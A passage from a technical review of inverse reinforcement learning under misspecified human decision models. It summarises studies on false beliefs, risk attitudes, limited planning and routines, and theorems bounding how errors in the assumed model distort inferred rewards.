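Their model also favors one of the person's conflicting wishes over the other, because it treats the undiscounted reward as the preference and the discounting as the error. Someone who thinks a pleasure now really is worth more than the same pleasure next week would reject that division, and might accept the whole formula, including the discounting, as a description of what they want.

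### Acting sensibly in an imagined world

People can also have false beliefs about how the world works. Suppose a person wants to move a cursor left, but the button they think moves it left moves it down instead. They press it repeatedly, and an observer who assumes they understand the buttons concludes that they want something at the bottom of the screen.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that a person with mistaken beliefs about the transition probabilities acts nearly optimally given those beliefs. Their decision model is maximum causal entropy, using the believed transition probabilities instead of the real ones. They first watch the person attempt tasks with known rewards and search for the beliefs that make the person's actions most likely. They then hold these beliefs fixed and infer rewards in new tasks.

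One training task is not enough, because if a person is always trying to reach the same target, their actions are consistent with a belief that every button leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several targets and look for a single set of beliefs that explains the person's actions across all of them. They also try a prior that treats each action as a mistaken attempt at some other real action. The prior helps when the person mixes up the buttons in the same way everywhere, but its effect varies when the confusion changes from place to place.

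In simulations, the method recovered false beliefs well. One simulated user steered a point mass as though the arrow keys set its velocity, ignoring inertia, and so overshot the target or circled around it. The method recovered exactly those beliefs. In a 7-by-7 grid with scrambled buttons, ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL failed to recover the simulated person's reward, but succeeded once it used the learned beliefs. A variant of an older method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first from known rewards.

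Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. Their actions best fit a version of the game's physics that ran more slowly than the real one. Reddy and colleagues used this estimate to build a system that helped the players. For each key press, the system worked out where the player would expect the craft to go under the slower physics, then chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

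These results don't establish that the players held false beliefs. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly would also play as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may also know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the real one is too demanding. The distinction hardly matters for assistance if the same correction works in every case. The players' goal was known, so the study tested whether the model could help them reach it. Only the simulations tested whether the model improves inference of an unknown reward.

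### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

An observer who assumes that people judge a gamble only by its average outcome may mistake caution for dislike. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) replace the average with a coherent risk measure in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, which extends earlier work with Anirudha Majumdar. A coherent risk measure is any rule for scoring an uncertain cost that satisfies four conditions. One is that a cost that is never higher than another must not count as riskier. Another is that the risk of two costs combined must not exceed the sum of their separate risks.

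The standard example is conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average. In the lunch example, setting out for the café is worth 4.4 if a table is free and 0.8 if not. A worker who considers only the worst half of outcomes (α = 0.5) averages over the 25% of days with no table and another 25% with one. The result is 2.6, so the worker stays in the canteen.

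That is also what setting out would be worth to a risk-neutral worker who believed the café was full half the time. The match is an example of a general theorem that every coherent risk measure equals the worst average cost over some set of probability distributions. A cautious person therefore behaves as if they suspected the odds were worse than stated. Singh and colleagues infer this set of distributions along with the costs, without fixing the form of the person's risk attitude in advance.

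A set of distributions can also describe the choices of people who don't know the odds. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People mostly prefer to draw from the first urn, whether red or black wins the prize. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can explain both choices, because it would have to give each colour a probability below one half. A person who considers several possible mixtures and judges each bet by the worst of them would prefer the first urn in both cases.

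Singh and colleagues tested the approach on ten people in a driving simulator. Each had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the car ahead did nothing, accelerated or braked, with probability 0.3 each, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. The researchers fitted the model to one minute of driving and tested its predictions on another. Some people drove close behind the car ahead, while others stayed far enough back that they could avoid any collision.

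For one very cautious driver, who stayed about six car-lengths behind the lead car, the risk-sensitive model's prediction errors were about 22% smaller on average than the risk-neutral model's. The inferred distributions gave the lead car a 50% to 85% chance of braking, although the true probability was 30%. The risk-neutral model did better at a few moments, mostly because the risk-sensitive model predicted earlier braking or gentler acceleration than actually occurred. Singh and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting the distributions to so little data.

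The comparison gave the risk-neutral model the true probabilities, which the driver had never seen. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from allowing for wrong beliefs rather than caution, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting the next second of driving. But a passenger who is misinformed about the leader would want the system to use the true odds, while a passenger who dislikes risk would still want it to be cautious after learning those odds.

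*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) models a person's attitudes to risk as part of how they learn Q-values, using a value function based on prospect theory.

### Planning only so far ahead

The models so far all assume that, apart from noise in the final choice, people perfectly compute the consequences of their distorted beliefs or values. But planning is hard, and people often start acting before they have worked out how to finish. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) models a person who examines a limited number of states in search of a plan, carries out the most promising partial plan, and then searches again from where it ended. The limit is random, usually moderate and rarely very large. The search is also random, but it favours states that seem close to the goal.

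In one test, a player moves through a maze to collect one of three gems, and each key opens one door and then disappears. A player who wants the blue gem might use their only key on the first door in the way, then find a second door behind it. If that mistake is irreversible, the action has a very low Q-value for someone who wants the blue gem, so an observer using Boltzmann rationality takes it as evidence for another goal. An observer using the limited-planning model expects this mistake from a player who doesn't look past the first door, and still takes the action as good evidence for the blue gem.

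The observer keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. As new actions arrive, it drops guesses that fit them badly and extends a plan only when the person has reached its end. This avoids computing a complete policy for every goal in advance. In the maze, the method took 3.3 seconds to start, while a version of Bayesian IRL took nearly an hour and still failed to find usable values.

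Eight people also guessed the player's goal at several points in ten runs, six of which contained detours or failures. Their average guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the limited-planning model's and 0.51 with Bayesian IRL's, even though the IRL version was given in advance the states the player would visit. When the player went back for a second key in one run, the guesses of both the people and the limited-planning model switched to the blue gem. Bayesian IRL still favoured the yellow one, because Boltzmann noise makes undoing a move fairly likely whatever the goal.

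Agreement with eight observers is weak evidence of accuracy, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran tests in which they knew the players' real goals. Three quarters of the way through runs by five human players, the model ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a puzzle about spelling words with blocks, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. On computer-generated runs in the maze, it beat the advantaged version of Bayesian IRL a quarter of the way through (74% against 44%) but not later (74% against 80%). The limited-planning model itself generated many of those runs, which should have favoured it.

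These tests involved choosing among at most 20 goals. Inferring a whole reward function is harder, because the observer must also learn how much the person would give up to get one thing rather than another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list the small set of goals as a limitation, and suggest that future models allow for goals that are steps towards something else.

### Choosing among familiar routines

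People also save effort by reusing routines. A taxi driver heading to a landmark next door to their workplace may drive the familiar route to work first and then go back one street. Cundy and Filan model this with options, which are ready-made policies that run until a stopping condition is met. At each decision point, the person chooses among options and single actions with Boltzmann noise.

The observer sees only the actions, and the same stretch of driving could be one routine or a dozen separate turns. The likelihood therefore sums over every sequence of options o that could have produced it:

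P(actions | R) = Σ P(actions | o) × P(o | R)

In a simulated city of 25 cells, the driver's reward function gave no penalty for entering a few cells, such as streets with little traffic. The driver used routines that were helpful but not quite optimal. As Cundy and Filan added trips, ordinary Bayesian IRL gave the true reward a steadily lower probability, while the hierarchical model continued to give it a high one. When the observer didn't know the driver's routines and had only a prior over possible destinations, the hierarchical model still gave the true reward a probability of 0.55 after five trips, compared with less than 0.03 for Bayesian IRL.

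The gain was smaller with real people. In the online game Wikispeedia, players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Cundy and Filan gave their model routines for reaching well-connected articles such as "United States" and "Europe", and found that using about 150 routines fitted the data best. The model had to tell a player's true target from another article the same distance away, so guessing would be right half the time. Adding the routines raised its accuracy from 62% to 66%. That matched a simple method based on the similarity of the articles' texts, but a method with hand-chosen features did better.

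The simulated driver followed the hierarchical model exactly, which may explain much of the difference between the two results. Wikispeedia players presumably also click on articles because their subjects are related to the target, and the model doesn't take the articles' content into account.

### The cost of adding biases

Each of these models covers one or two errors, but people make many more. Chan and colleagues simulate biased people partly because real participants have a mixture of biases, some of them unidentified, and an experimenter cannot assign them. Even the biases in their catalogue can combine in many ways. Ten settings for each of the five terms in the Bellman equation make 100,000 decision models. With 64 candidate rewards, as in one of their simulations, an observer considering every combination would have to solve 6.4 million planning problems. Cundy and Filan's method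 has a similar difficulty, because the number of option sequences that fit a record can grow exponentially with the number of places that routines can lead to.

Biases also interact, so their strengths can't always be measured separately and then combined. With ω = −0.5, the patient office worker (γ = 0.9) believes there is a 33% chance of a free table. For the impatient worker (γ = 0.4), the same ω gives 57%, because the pessimism formula uses discounted values and the impatient worker discounts a distant disappointment more. The belief also depends on the scale of the rewards. If an engineer doubled all the numbers in the patient worker's reward function, ω = −0.5 would imply a belief of only 8%. Anyone who used ω from one study in another would therefore need to know how both studies scaled their rewards.

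The parameters also vary across people and tasks. The drivers in Singh and colleagues' simulator had very different attitudes to the same risk. The slowed-down physics that explained how the Lunar Lander players behaved is specific to that game and is little help in predicting how they would misjudge a bicycle or a saucepan. A person's routines depend on where they have lived and worked. Estimating such details from data avoids some of the guesswork, but Reddy and colleagues could do this reliably only after observing people in tasks whose rewards were already known.

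A detailed model can also lead an observer to correct a mistake that the person did not make. Someone who visits the doughnut shop twice and the café once may simply like doughnuts and want a change now and then. An observer whose model includes temptation but not a taste for variety could conclude that this person would be better off going to the café every day.

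## What theorems say about a wrong decision model

Every decision model leaves out some of the errors that people make, so the model used by a learner (the system that infers the reward) is always at least slightly wrong. This would do little harm if small errors in the model led only to small errors in the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors each standard model tolerates.

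### A person who follows one model and a learner who assumes another

Let g be the decision model that a person really follows and f the one that the learner assumes. Each turns a reward function into a policy. A person with the true reward function R* behaves according to g(R*), and the learner looks for a reward function R_H that would produce the same policy under its own model:

f(R_H) = g(R*)

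If f and g differ, R_H can be wrong even when it fits the behaviour perfectly. For example, the diner who prefers dish B but orders dish A eight times in ten out of habit behaves exactly like a Boltzmann-rational diner who prefers A.

Skalse and Abate call an assumed decision model f robust to the true model g if the learned reward R_H is close enough to the true reward R* for every possible R*. They also require that f would recover a close enough reward if f were the right model, and that g never produces behaviour impossible under f. The learner is given the policy itself, which amounts to unlimited data.

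The theorems use two standards of "close enough". The weaker one requires R_H and R* to have the same optimal policies. The stronger one requires the order of all policies by expected total reward to be the same under both.

Suppose three dishes have true rewards of 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, and a learner infers 3, 1 and 0. Always ordering A is optimal under both sets of rewards, so the inferred rewards meet the weaker standard. But under the true rewards, always ordering B is better than ordering A and C half the time each (an average of 2 against 1.5), and the inferred rewards reverse this ranking (1 against 1.5). The error would matter if diners could no longer order A directly and had to choose between B and a surprise meal that was equally likely to be A or C.

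### What the standard models tolerate

| Assumed model | Recovers the optimal policies if | Recovers the ordering of all policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | The model is exactly right and people sometimes take every optimal action | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann rationality | People give every action some probability, and the best actions the most | The only error is in β |
| Maximum causal entropy | People act as the model predicts for some reward with the same optimal policies | The only error is in the weight on entropy |

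Any error in the assumption of perfect optimality can mislead the learner, because the learner uses only the set of actions that a person takes in each state. If people take all their optimal actions and no others, each such set corresponds to one class of rewards with the same optimal policies. A person who follows any other model will, for some reward function, take a different set of actions, and the learner will then infer a reward from the wrong class. Even when the model is right, the learner cannot infer how people rank the policies they never follow.

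For Boltzmann rationality, the condition for recovering the optimal policies is that in every state s

π(a | s) > 0 for every action a, and argmax π(a | s) = argmax Q(s, a)

where argmax means the action or actions with the highest value. Skalse and Abate think that the first part is dispensable in practice, because most sensible algorithms would treat an action that a person never takes as a rare one. The second part is essential. The learner infers the highest Q-value for whichever action is most common, so the most common action has to be the best one.

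Suppose a diner with the true rewards above orders A 80% of the time and mistakenly orders B and C 10% of the time each, regardless of which of those two is better. The Boltzmann formula doesn't describe this diner, who is as likely to make a large mistake as a small one. With β = 1, the learner correctly infers that A is the best dish, by ln 8, or 2.08, over each of the others, but wrongly infers that B and C are equally good.

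This largely explains why random errors do less harm than systematic ones. People who make random errors usually still choose the best action most often, but a habit or temptation can make them choose a worse one more often. The diner who prefers B but usually orders A violates the condition, as does someone who wants to wait for a larger reward but usually takes a smaller one when it is within reach. In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming that biased people were Boltzmann-rational harmed inference.

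But the condition does not separate random from systematic errors perfectly. A diner who prefers B but has a habit of ordering something else still satisfies it if the habit is weak enough that B remains the more common order. A commuter with no bias can also fail it. Suppose the commuter slightly prefers buses to the car and takes a bus on 55% of days, split evenly between a red bus and an identical blue one. The car is then the most common single choice, at 45% against 27.5% for each bus, and a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that the car is better than either bus by 0.49.

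Maximum causal entropy can violate the condition too, since people who choose this way value having several options. Suppose someone can go to a canteen worth 3 or to a street with three stalls worth 2.5 each, with no discounting and β = 1. Under maximum causal entropy, the street is worth 2.5 + ln 3, or about 3.6, so the person goes there 65% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the street is better, although no stall is as good as the canteen.

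### Why β matters in practice

A Boltzmann learner compensates for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards, which leaves the ordering of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds for any positive β, even if the true β differs from one reward function to another, as it would if people took more care when they had more at stake.

Yet Ghosal and colleagues found that estimating β improved inference. One reason is that their learners had only a few pieces of feedback. A learner that assumes too high a β draws too strong a conclusion from each slip, and a short record may consist mostly of slips. A diner who prefers A to B by 1 and has β = 1 will order B more often than A in about 5% of runs of 11 meals, but in fewer than one in a million runs of 101, so even a learner that assumes too high a β will identify the preferred dish given enough meals.

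Another reason is that the learner cannot rescale the rewards if a prior has already fixed their size. Rescaling also does harm when a system weighs two people's rewards against each other, as with the diners who shared a dish.

The theorem also requires β to be the same in every state. A person who chooses carefully in some states and carelessly in others still takes the best action more often than any other, so the learner finds the optimal policies. But the learner exaggerates the differences between actions in the careful states relative to those in the careless ones, so it may get the ordering of policies wrong.

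### Different rewards, same behaviour

Two quite different reward functions can put all policies in the same order. One way to produce such a pair is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The additions cancel over time because a person loses on leaving a state what they gained from its potential on entering it, and the factor γ makes the two amounts equal in present value. In a task that continues indefinitely, every policy's total changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the ordering of policies stays the same.

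Suppose someone with γ = 0.9 can either stay at home, which is worth 0, or enrol in a course. The course might be a pleasant evening class, with a reward of 0.5 now and nothing later, or a gruelling one, with a reward of −89.5 now and 100 a step later. Both courses are worth 0.5 in total, since −89.5 + 0.9 × 100 = 0.5. Potential shaping, with a potential of −100 for being enrolled, turns the first pair of rewards into the second. At β = 1, the person enrols 62% of the time in either case.

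Another way is to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution. Suppose a walk to a café ends at a free table with probability 0.75 and at the counter otherwise. Rewards of 6 for the table and 2 for the counter average 5, and so do rewards of 4 for the table and 8 for the counter. If the person has no more decisions to make on arrival, both pairs of rewards lead to the same choice between walking and staying.

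Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The first two do not change the behaviour that Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy predicts. A learner that correctly assumes either model therefore recovers the full ranking of policies.

The agreement holds only for the transition probabilities and discount factor under which the learner observed the person. If the café had a free table only half the time, the rewards of 6 and 2 would average 4, while the rewards of 4 and 8 would average 6. Skalse and Abate conclude in their longer 2024 paper that this ambiguity is harmless if the system uses the reward in the environment where it was learned, but that the standard models cannot guarantee good behaviour in a new environment.

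### Measuring the error

The 2023 theorems treat two rewards as either equivalent or not, so they cannot distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace this with a distance called STARC, which Skalse had developed with other colleagues. It takes three steps:

1. For each reward function, take all those that differ from it by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and keep the one with the smallest size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).
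2. Divide that reward function by its size, so that doubling all the rewards makes no difference.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in reverse order. For a repeated choice between dishes, the first step subtracts the average reward from each dish's reward. The rewards (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0) are 0.19 apart. When the diner slips at random, the learner infers (2.08, 0, 0), which is 0.35 from the true rewards (3, 2, 0).

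A small STARC distance limits how much a person can lose. If the inferred reward ranks policy A at least as high as policy B, then by switching from B to A the person loses at most a fixed multiple of the distance, measured as a share of the difference between their best and worst policies. A large distance guarantees that some such switch causes a large loss. Skalse and Abate argue that STARC is therefore essentially the right measure, since any other measure with both properties differs from it by at most constant factors.

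The paper describes a distance of 0.5 as typical of rewards that are nearly orthogonal, or unrelated. By its own formula, orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. An error of 0.5 is therefore large, but not quite as large as the description suggests.

### Small errors in the predicted behaviour

Skalse and Abate show that a decision model that predicts behaviour almost correctly leads to an almost correct reward only if rewards that are far apart, by a given distance measure, always lead to clearly different behaviour. They prove that no continuous model has this property. A model is continuous if a tiny change in the rewards causes only a tiny change in behaviour, as is the case for Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy.

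The diner example shows why. At β = 1, a diner who prefers A by 0.001 orders it 50.025% of the time, and one who prefers B by 0.001 orders A 49.975% of the time. The two behave almost identically, but the STARC distance between their reward functions is 1. A very small error in the decision model could therefore lead the learner to mistake one for the other.

Requiring the reward function to have some minimum size does not exclude people who hardly care about anything. Adding 10 to the reward for each dish makes the rewards large without changing what the diner prefers, and rewards of 10.001 and 10 are still almost indistinguishable from rewards of 10 and 10.001. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem remains even if every reward function has the same size.

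A requirement on the differences between rewards would work better. Suppose the learner knows that the diner's rewards for two dishes differ by at least 1 and that β = 1. The diner then orders the better dish at least 73% of the time, so a small error in the model cannot reverse the learner's conclusion about which dish is better. With more than two dishes, the differences also need an upper limit, because a diner with very strong preferences almost always orders the favourite and reveals little about the other dishes.

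But the learner has to know β to set these limits. A diner who orders A 50.025% of the time could have a trivial preference for it, or a strong preference that they act on very carelessly. If the preference is trivial, serving the wrong dish does almost no harm and the STARC distance of 1 exaggerates it, whereas a strong preference would justify that distance.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

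Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses a reward of 10 now over a reward of 12 three steps later. The choice is sensible because the later reward is worth only 12 × 0.9³ = 8.75 to them now. A learner that assumes perfect optimality and a discount factor of 0.99 infers that the later reward is below 10 / 0.99³ = 10.31, so it underestimates the reward because it doesn't account for how impatient the person is.

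Assuming Boltzmann rationality does not fix this. At β = 1, the person takes the 10 78% of the time, and a learner given β and the value of the immediate reward infers that the later one is worth 9.02. If the delay falls to one step, the person will usually wait, because the later reward is then worth 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 to them, but a system that used the learner's estimate would take the 10.

A smaller error does less harm in this example. A learner that assumed a factor of 0.91 would estimate the later reward at 11.61 and correctly predict that the person would wait one step for it. But Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ordering, although in 2023 they had expected it to give one. If two discount factors differ at all, and actions have any effect on what happens next, some pair of reward functions leads to a STARC distance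 of at least 0.5.

For example, suppose the learner is given the reward of 100 that the gruelling course brings one step later, and has to infer how unpleasant the course is. It observes the person enrol 62% of the time, assumes a discount factor of 0.91, and infers a present reward of −90.5, since −90.5 + 0.91 × 100 = 0.5. The person's real discount factor is 0.9, and the true present reward is −89.5. With the real factor, the learner's rewards for enrolling add up to −0.5, so its reward function ranks staying at home above enrolling. Larger costs and benefits would allow an even smaller error in the discount factor to reverse the ranking.

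The theorem applies to every decision model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping. These include all three standard models and probably any other that discounts by a constant factor. In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate left open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting. The proof does not carry over directly, because a loss and a gain that cancel when a person looks ahead from one day may not cancel when the person looks ahead from the next.

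The proof of the corresponding result for transition probabilities uses S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps the expected reward of each action the same. In one example, an agent moves around a grid where any step may slip diagonally, so trying to go right moves it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. No behaviour on the slippery grid can distinguish the two functions. However, if the learner assumes that the agent never slips, going right has a reward of 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

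### How far the worst cases reach

In all these theorems, a model fails if it goes wrong for even one pair of reward functions, even if it works for nearly every other pair. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest restricting the analysis to a set of likely rewards, such as simple ones. Any guarantee for the set then holds with the probability that the person's true reward belongs to it. This can remove the negative results. For example, if only one transition in the task carries reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, so an error in it does no harm by the weaker standard. But if the restriction excludes the person's true reward, it introduces a new error.

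Rewards like those of the gruelling course can be realistic. Degrees, mortgages and surgery all involve large costs and benefits at different times, and people's decisions about them may depend on a small difference between the two. A learner would need an accurate discount factor to study such decisions, but would hardly need one to study which of two meals a person eats today.

The theorems also use the same discount factor and transition probabilities to evaluate the true and the inferred reward. If a system plans with the discount factor or probabilities that the learner wrongly assumed, the errors can cancel. In the course example, a system that used a discount factor of 0.91 and a present reward of −90.5 would correctly recommend enrolling. In general, a Boltzmann learner infers the same differences in Q-value that produced the person's choices, up to an error in β, so planning with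 its own assumptions in the same environment leads to the person's best policy. The errors cause harm when someone later corrects the assumptions, uses the reward in a new environment, or treats it as a description of what the person wants.

Skalse and Abate conclude that engineers should be cautious about using IRL to find out what people want. They recommend examining the learned rewards and combining behavioural data with other sources. That advice seems right, but the theorems rule out only a general guarantee and do not show how often serious errors occur.

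### Conditions under which small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by a list of parameters, θ, and choose the parameters that make the observed actions most likely under the assumed decision model. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and the error in the decision model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average of ln(p/q) over the person's actions, where p is an action's true probability and q is its probability under the model.

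They first show that when actions are continuous, for any set of observations and any assumed model, one can construct a true model that is as close to the assumed one as desired but leads to a very large error in the inferred reward. In their example, actions and the parameter θ both lie between 0 and 1, and people with a higher θ prefer higher actions. The learner sees a single action of 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But the person's θ is near 0, and people with such low values greatly overestimate the reward in a tiny interval around the observed action.

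This true model stays close to the assumed one because the interval is so narrow that the person rarely chooses an action within it. But this also means that the person would rarely produce the observed data. Hong and colleagues consider the construction adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice, since it places the bias exactly where the observations fall.

Their positive result is the bound

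expected ‖θ_H − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × expected KL divergence

where θ_H holds the inferred parameters and θ* the true ones. The expectation on the right is over the states that the person visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, to curve downwards by at least c everywhere. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single θ fits the data best.

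With unlimited data, the bound follows from comparing how well different parameters fit. Because of the curvature, parameters at a distance d from the best-fitting ones fit worse by at least (c/2)d². The true parameters fit worse than the best-fitting ones by at most the KL divergence, so for them (c/2)d² cannot exceed that divergence. The argument needs curvature only in the learner's model, so engineers can check this condition without access to the person's true decision model, which they have no way to check.

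Let θ be the diner's preference for A over B, between −2 and 2. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, c is then 0.105. If the diner prefers A by 1 but orders it 80% of the time instead of the predicted 73%, the KL divergence is 0.013. The bound then limits the error in θ to 0.49, and the actual error is 0.39. If θ could lie anywhere between −5 and 5, c would fall to 0.0066 and the limit would rise to 1.97, too large to establish which dish the diner prefers. If the diner instead prefers B by 1 but orders A 80% of the time from habit, the limit is 3.4 even for the narrower range, so the bound excludes no value of θ in that range.

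Hong and colleagues also show that the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. These upper bounds are very loose. In the choice between a reward of 10 now and 12 in three steps, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.9 has a KL divergence of 0.008, while the bound is 53.

### Why the two sets of results do not conflict

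A bound in proportion to the error in the discount factor is compatible with the theorem that even the smallest such error can be disastrous, because the two results concern different sets of rewards. If the possible rewards include both the pleasant evening class and the gruelling course, moving from one towards the other leaves the person's behaviour unchanged, so the likelihood is flat in that direction, c is zero and no single θ fits best. Hong and colleagues' assumptions exclude exactly the pairs of rewards on which Skalse and Abate's proof depends.

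Skalse and Abate object to the assumption of a single best-fitting reward, which they say fails in most real cases. Hong and colleagues make this assumption to study wrong models separately from ambiguity, but they also call it rather strong. The theorem on discount factors suggests that studying the two separately misses much of the danger, because a wrong discount factor does the most damage among rewards that cannot be distinguished by observing behaviour.

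They also object that strong log-concavity is opaque and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it typically holds. Hong and colleagues explain it roughly as requiring that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it does not become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. They give a counterexample of their own, a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

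The third objection is to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot without changing what the person prefers, while a change from 0.001 to −0.001 barely moves them but reverses a preference. The almost indifferent diner therefore doesn't affect Hong and colleagues' bound, but makes every continuous model fail under STARC. Parameter distance suits problems in which the parameter has a fixed meaning, such as a location.

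Hong and colleagues ran experiments of that kind, with a single unknown number to infer. In three small gridworlds, the number was the reward for reaching a goal past lava, and a nearer waypoint offered a reward of 1. The simulated people either underestimated the 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction or discounted the future too steeply. In a version of the game Lunar Lander, the number was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated players either misjudged the effect of their thrusters or had not finished learning to play. In every case, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence.

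Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers treated the imitating policy as the true model of the players, and gave the learner a model that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. As the imitating policy's share of the mixture rose, the error in the inferred position fell, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

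Each step in that test moved the learner's model straight towards the right answer, which made improvement easy. Researchers usually refine a decision model by adding one bias at a time. If a person has two biases that partly offset each other, such as overestimating the chance of a free table at a café and dreading the walk there too much, a model that includes only one of them may predict behaviour worse than a model with neither.

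## What experiments show about a wrong decision model

Measuring how much harm a wrong decision model does requires comparing the inferred reward with the true one, and nobody has access to a real person's true reward. Chan and colleagues point out that asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem, because their answers may be biased too. An experimenter who is wrong about how people err would also be wrong about which answers to trust. Researchers therefore either simulate people whose rewards they have chosen or give real people a reward to pursue.

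### Simulated people with known rewards

Chan and colleagues ran simulations on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 2 actions, in which every action could lead to either of two next states. Three states carried rewards with four possible values each, so there were 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. Simulated people, each with one bias from the catalogue of changes to the Bellman equation, acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. An observer then applied Bayes' rule exactly, so approximation could not introduce errors.

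The score was log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the observer finally assigns to the true reward. Lower is better, and an observer who considers all 64 rewards equally likely scores ln 64, or 4.16. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With two candidate rewards, an observer who stays at 50% scores 0.69, while one who is always 99% sure and right half the time scores 2.31. The confident observer would have to be right about 85% of the time to match the undecided one.

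If the prior and the decision model are both correct, watching more behaviour cannot increase the average log loss, but it can if the decision model is wrong. Chan and colleagues found such an increase when they compared an observer who knew each person's bias with one who assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the biases themselves, and sometimes the observer who made it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior.

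This can happen in a five-by-five gridworld of ice with holes and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. Suppose a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the nearby reward because the other is more than four steps away. A Boltzmann-rational person would take that path only if the nearby reward were not much smaller than the distant one, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward is not much larger. But the short-sighted person would have taken the same path however large the distant reward was.

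Using β = 10 probably exaggerates the damage, since Ghosal and colleagues later found that estimating β greatly reduced regret for some biased demonstrators.

An approximate model of the bias was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength still had a much lower log loss than a Boltzmann observer. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also helped. An observer who assumed steep discounting did better than a Boltzmann observer when the person in fact planned only a few steps ahead, and so did an observer who assumed a short planning horizon when the person in fact discounted steeply. Under the worst-case theorems, small errors in a model can have terrible consequences, but in these simulations even fairly large errors usually did not.

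### When a bias reveals more

Chan and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that biased people can be easier to learn from than perfectly rational people. When the observer knew the bias exactly, every type of bias except the one based on prospect theory had at least one strength that gave a lower log loss than perfect optimality. With 30 steps of behaviour, strong optimism (ω = 3.16) gave the lowest log loss, followed by the formula for the illusion of control with n = 0.1. That setting is the opposite of an illusion of control, because a person with n = 0.1 would treat a 75% chance of a free café table as 53%.

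This comparison used each bias at the strength best for inference, so it shows only that a bias can help. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

The clearest example is a driving task in which a simulated driver tried to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed. The driver repeatedly planned a few steps ahead and carried out only the first step. The observer knew how far ahead the driver planned and had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. The four functions differed only in how much speed mattered.

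| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred to true reward weights | Return from the inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The observer learned almost nothing about the rewards of drivers who planned seven steps ahead, because they all merged in much the same way, however much they cared about speed. Its log loss for these drivers was close to ln 4, or 1.386, which is the loss from guessing evenly among the four rewards. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead overtook the front car by going off the road if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise.

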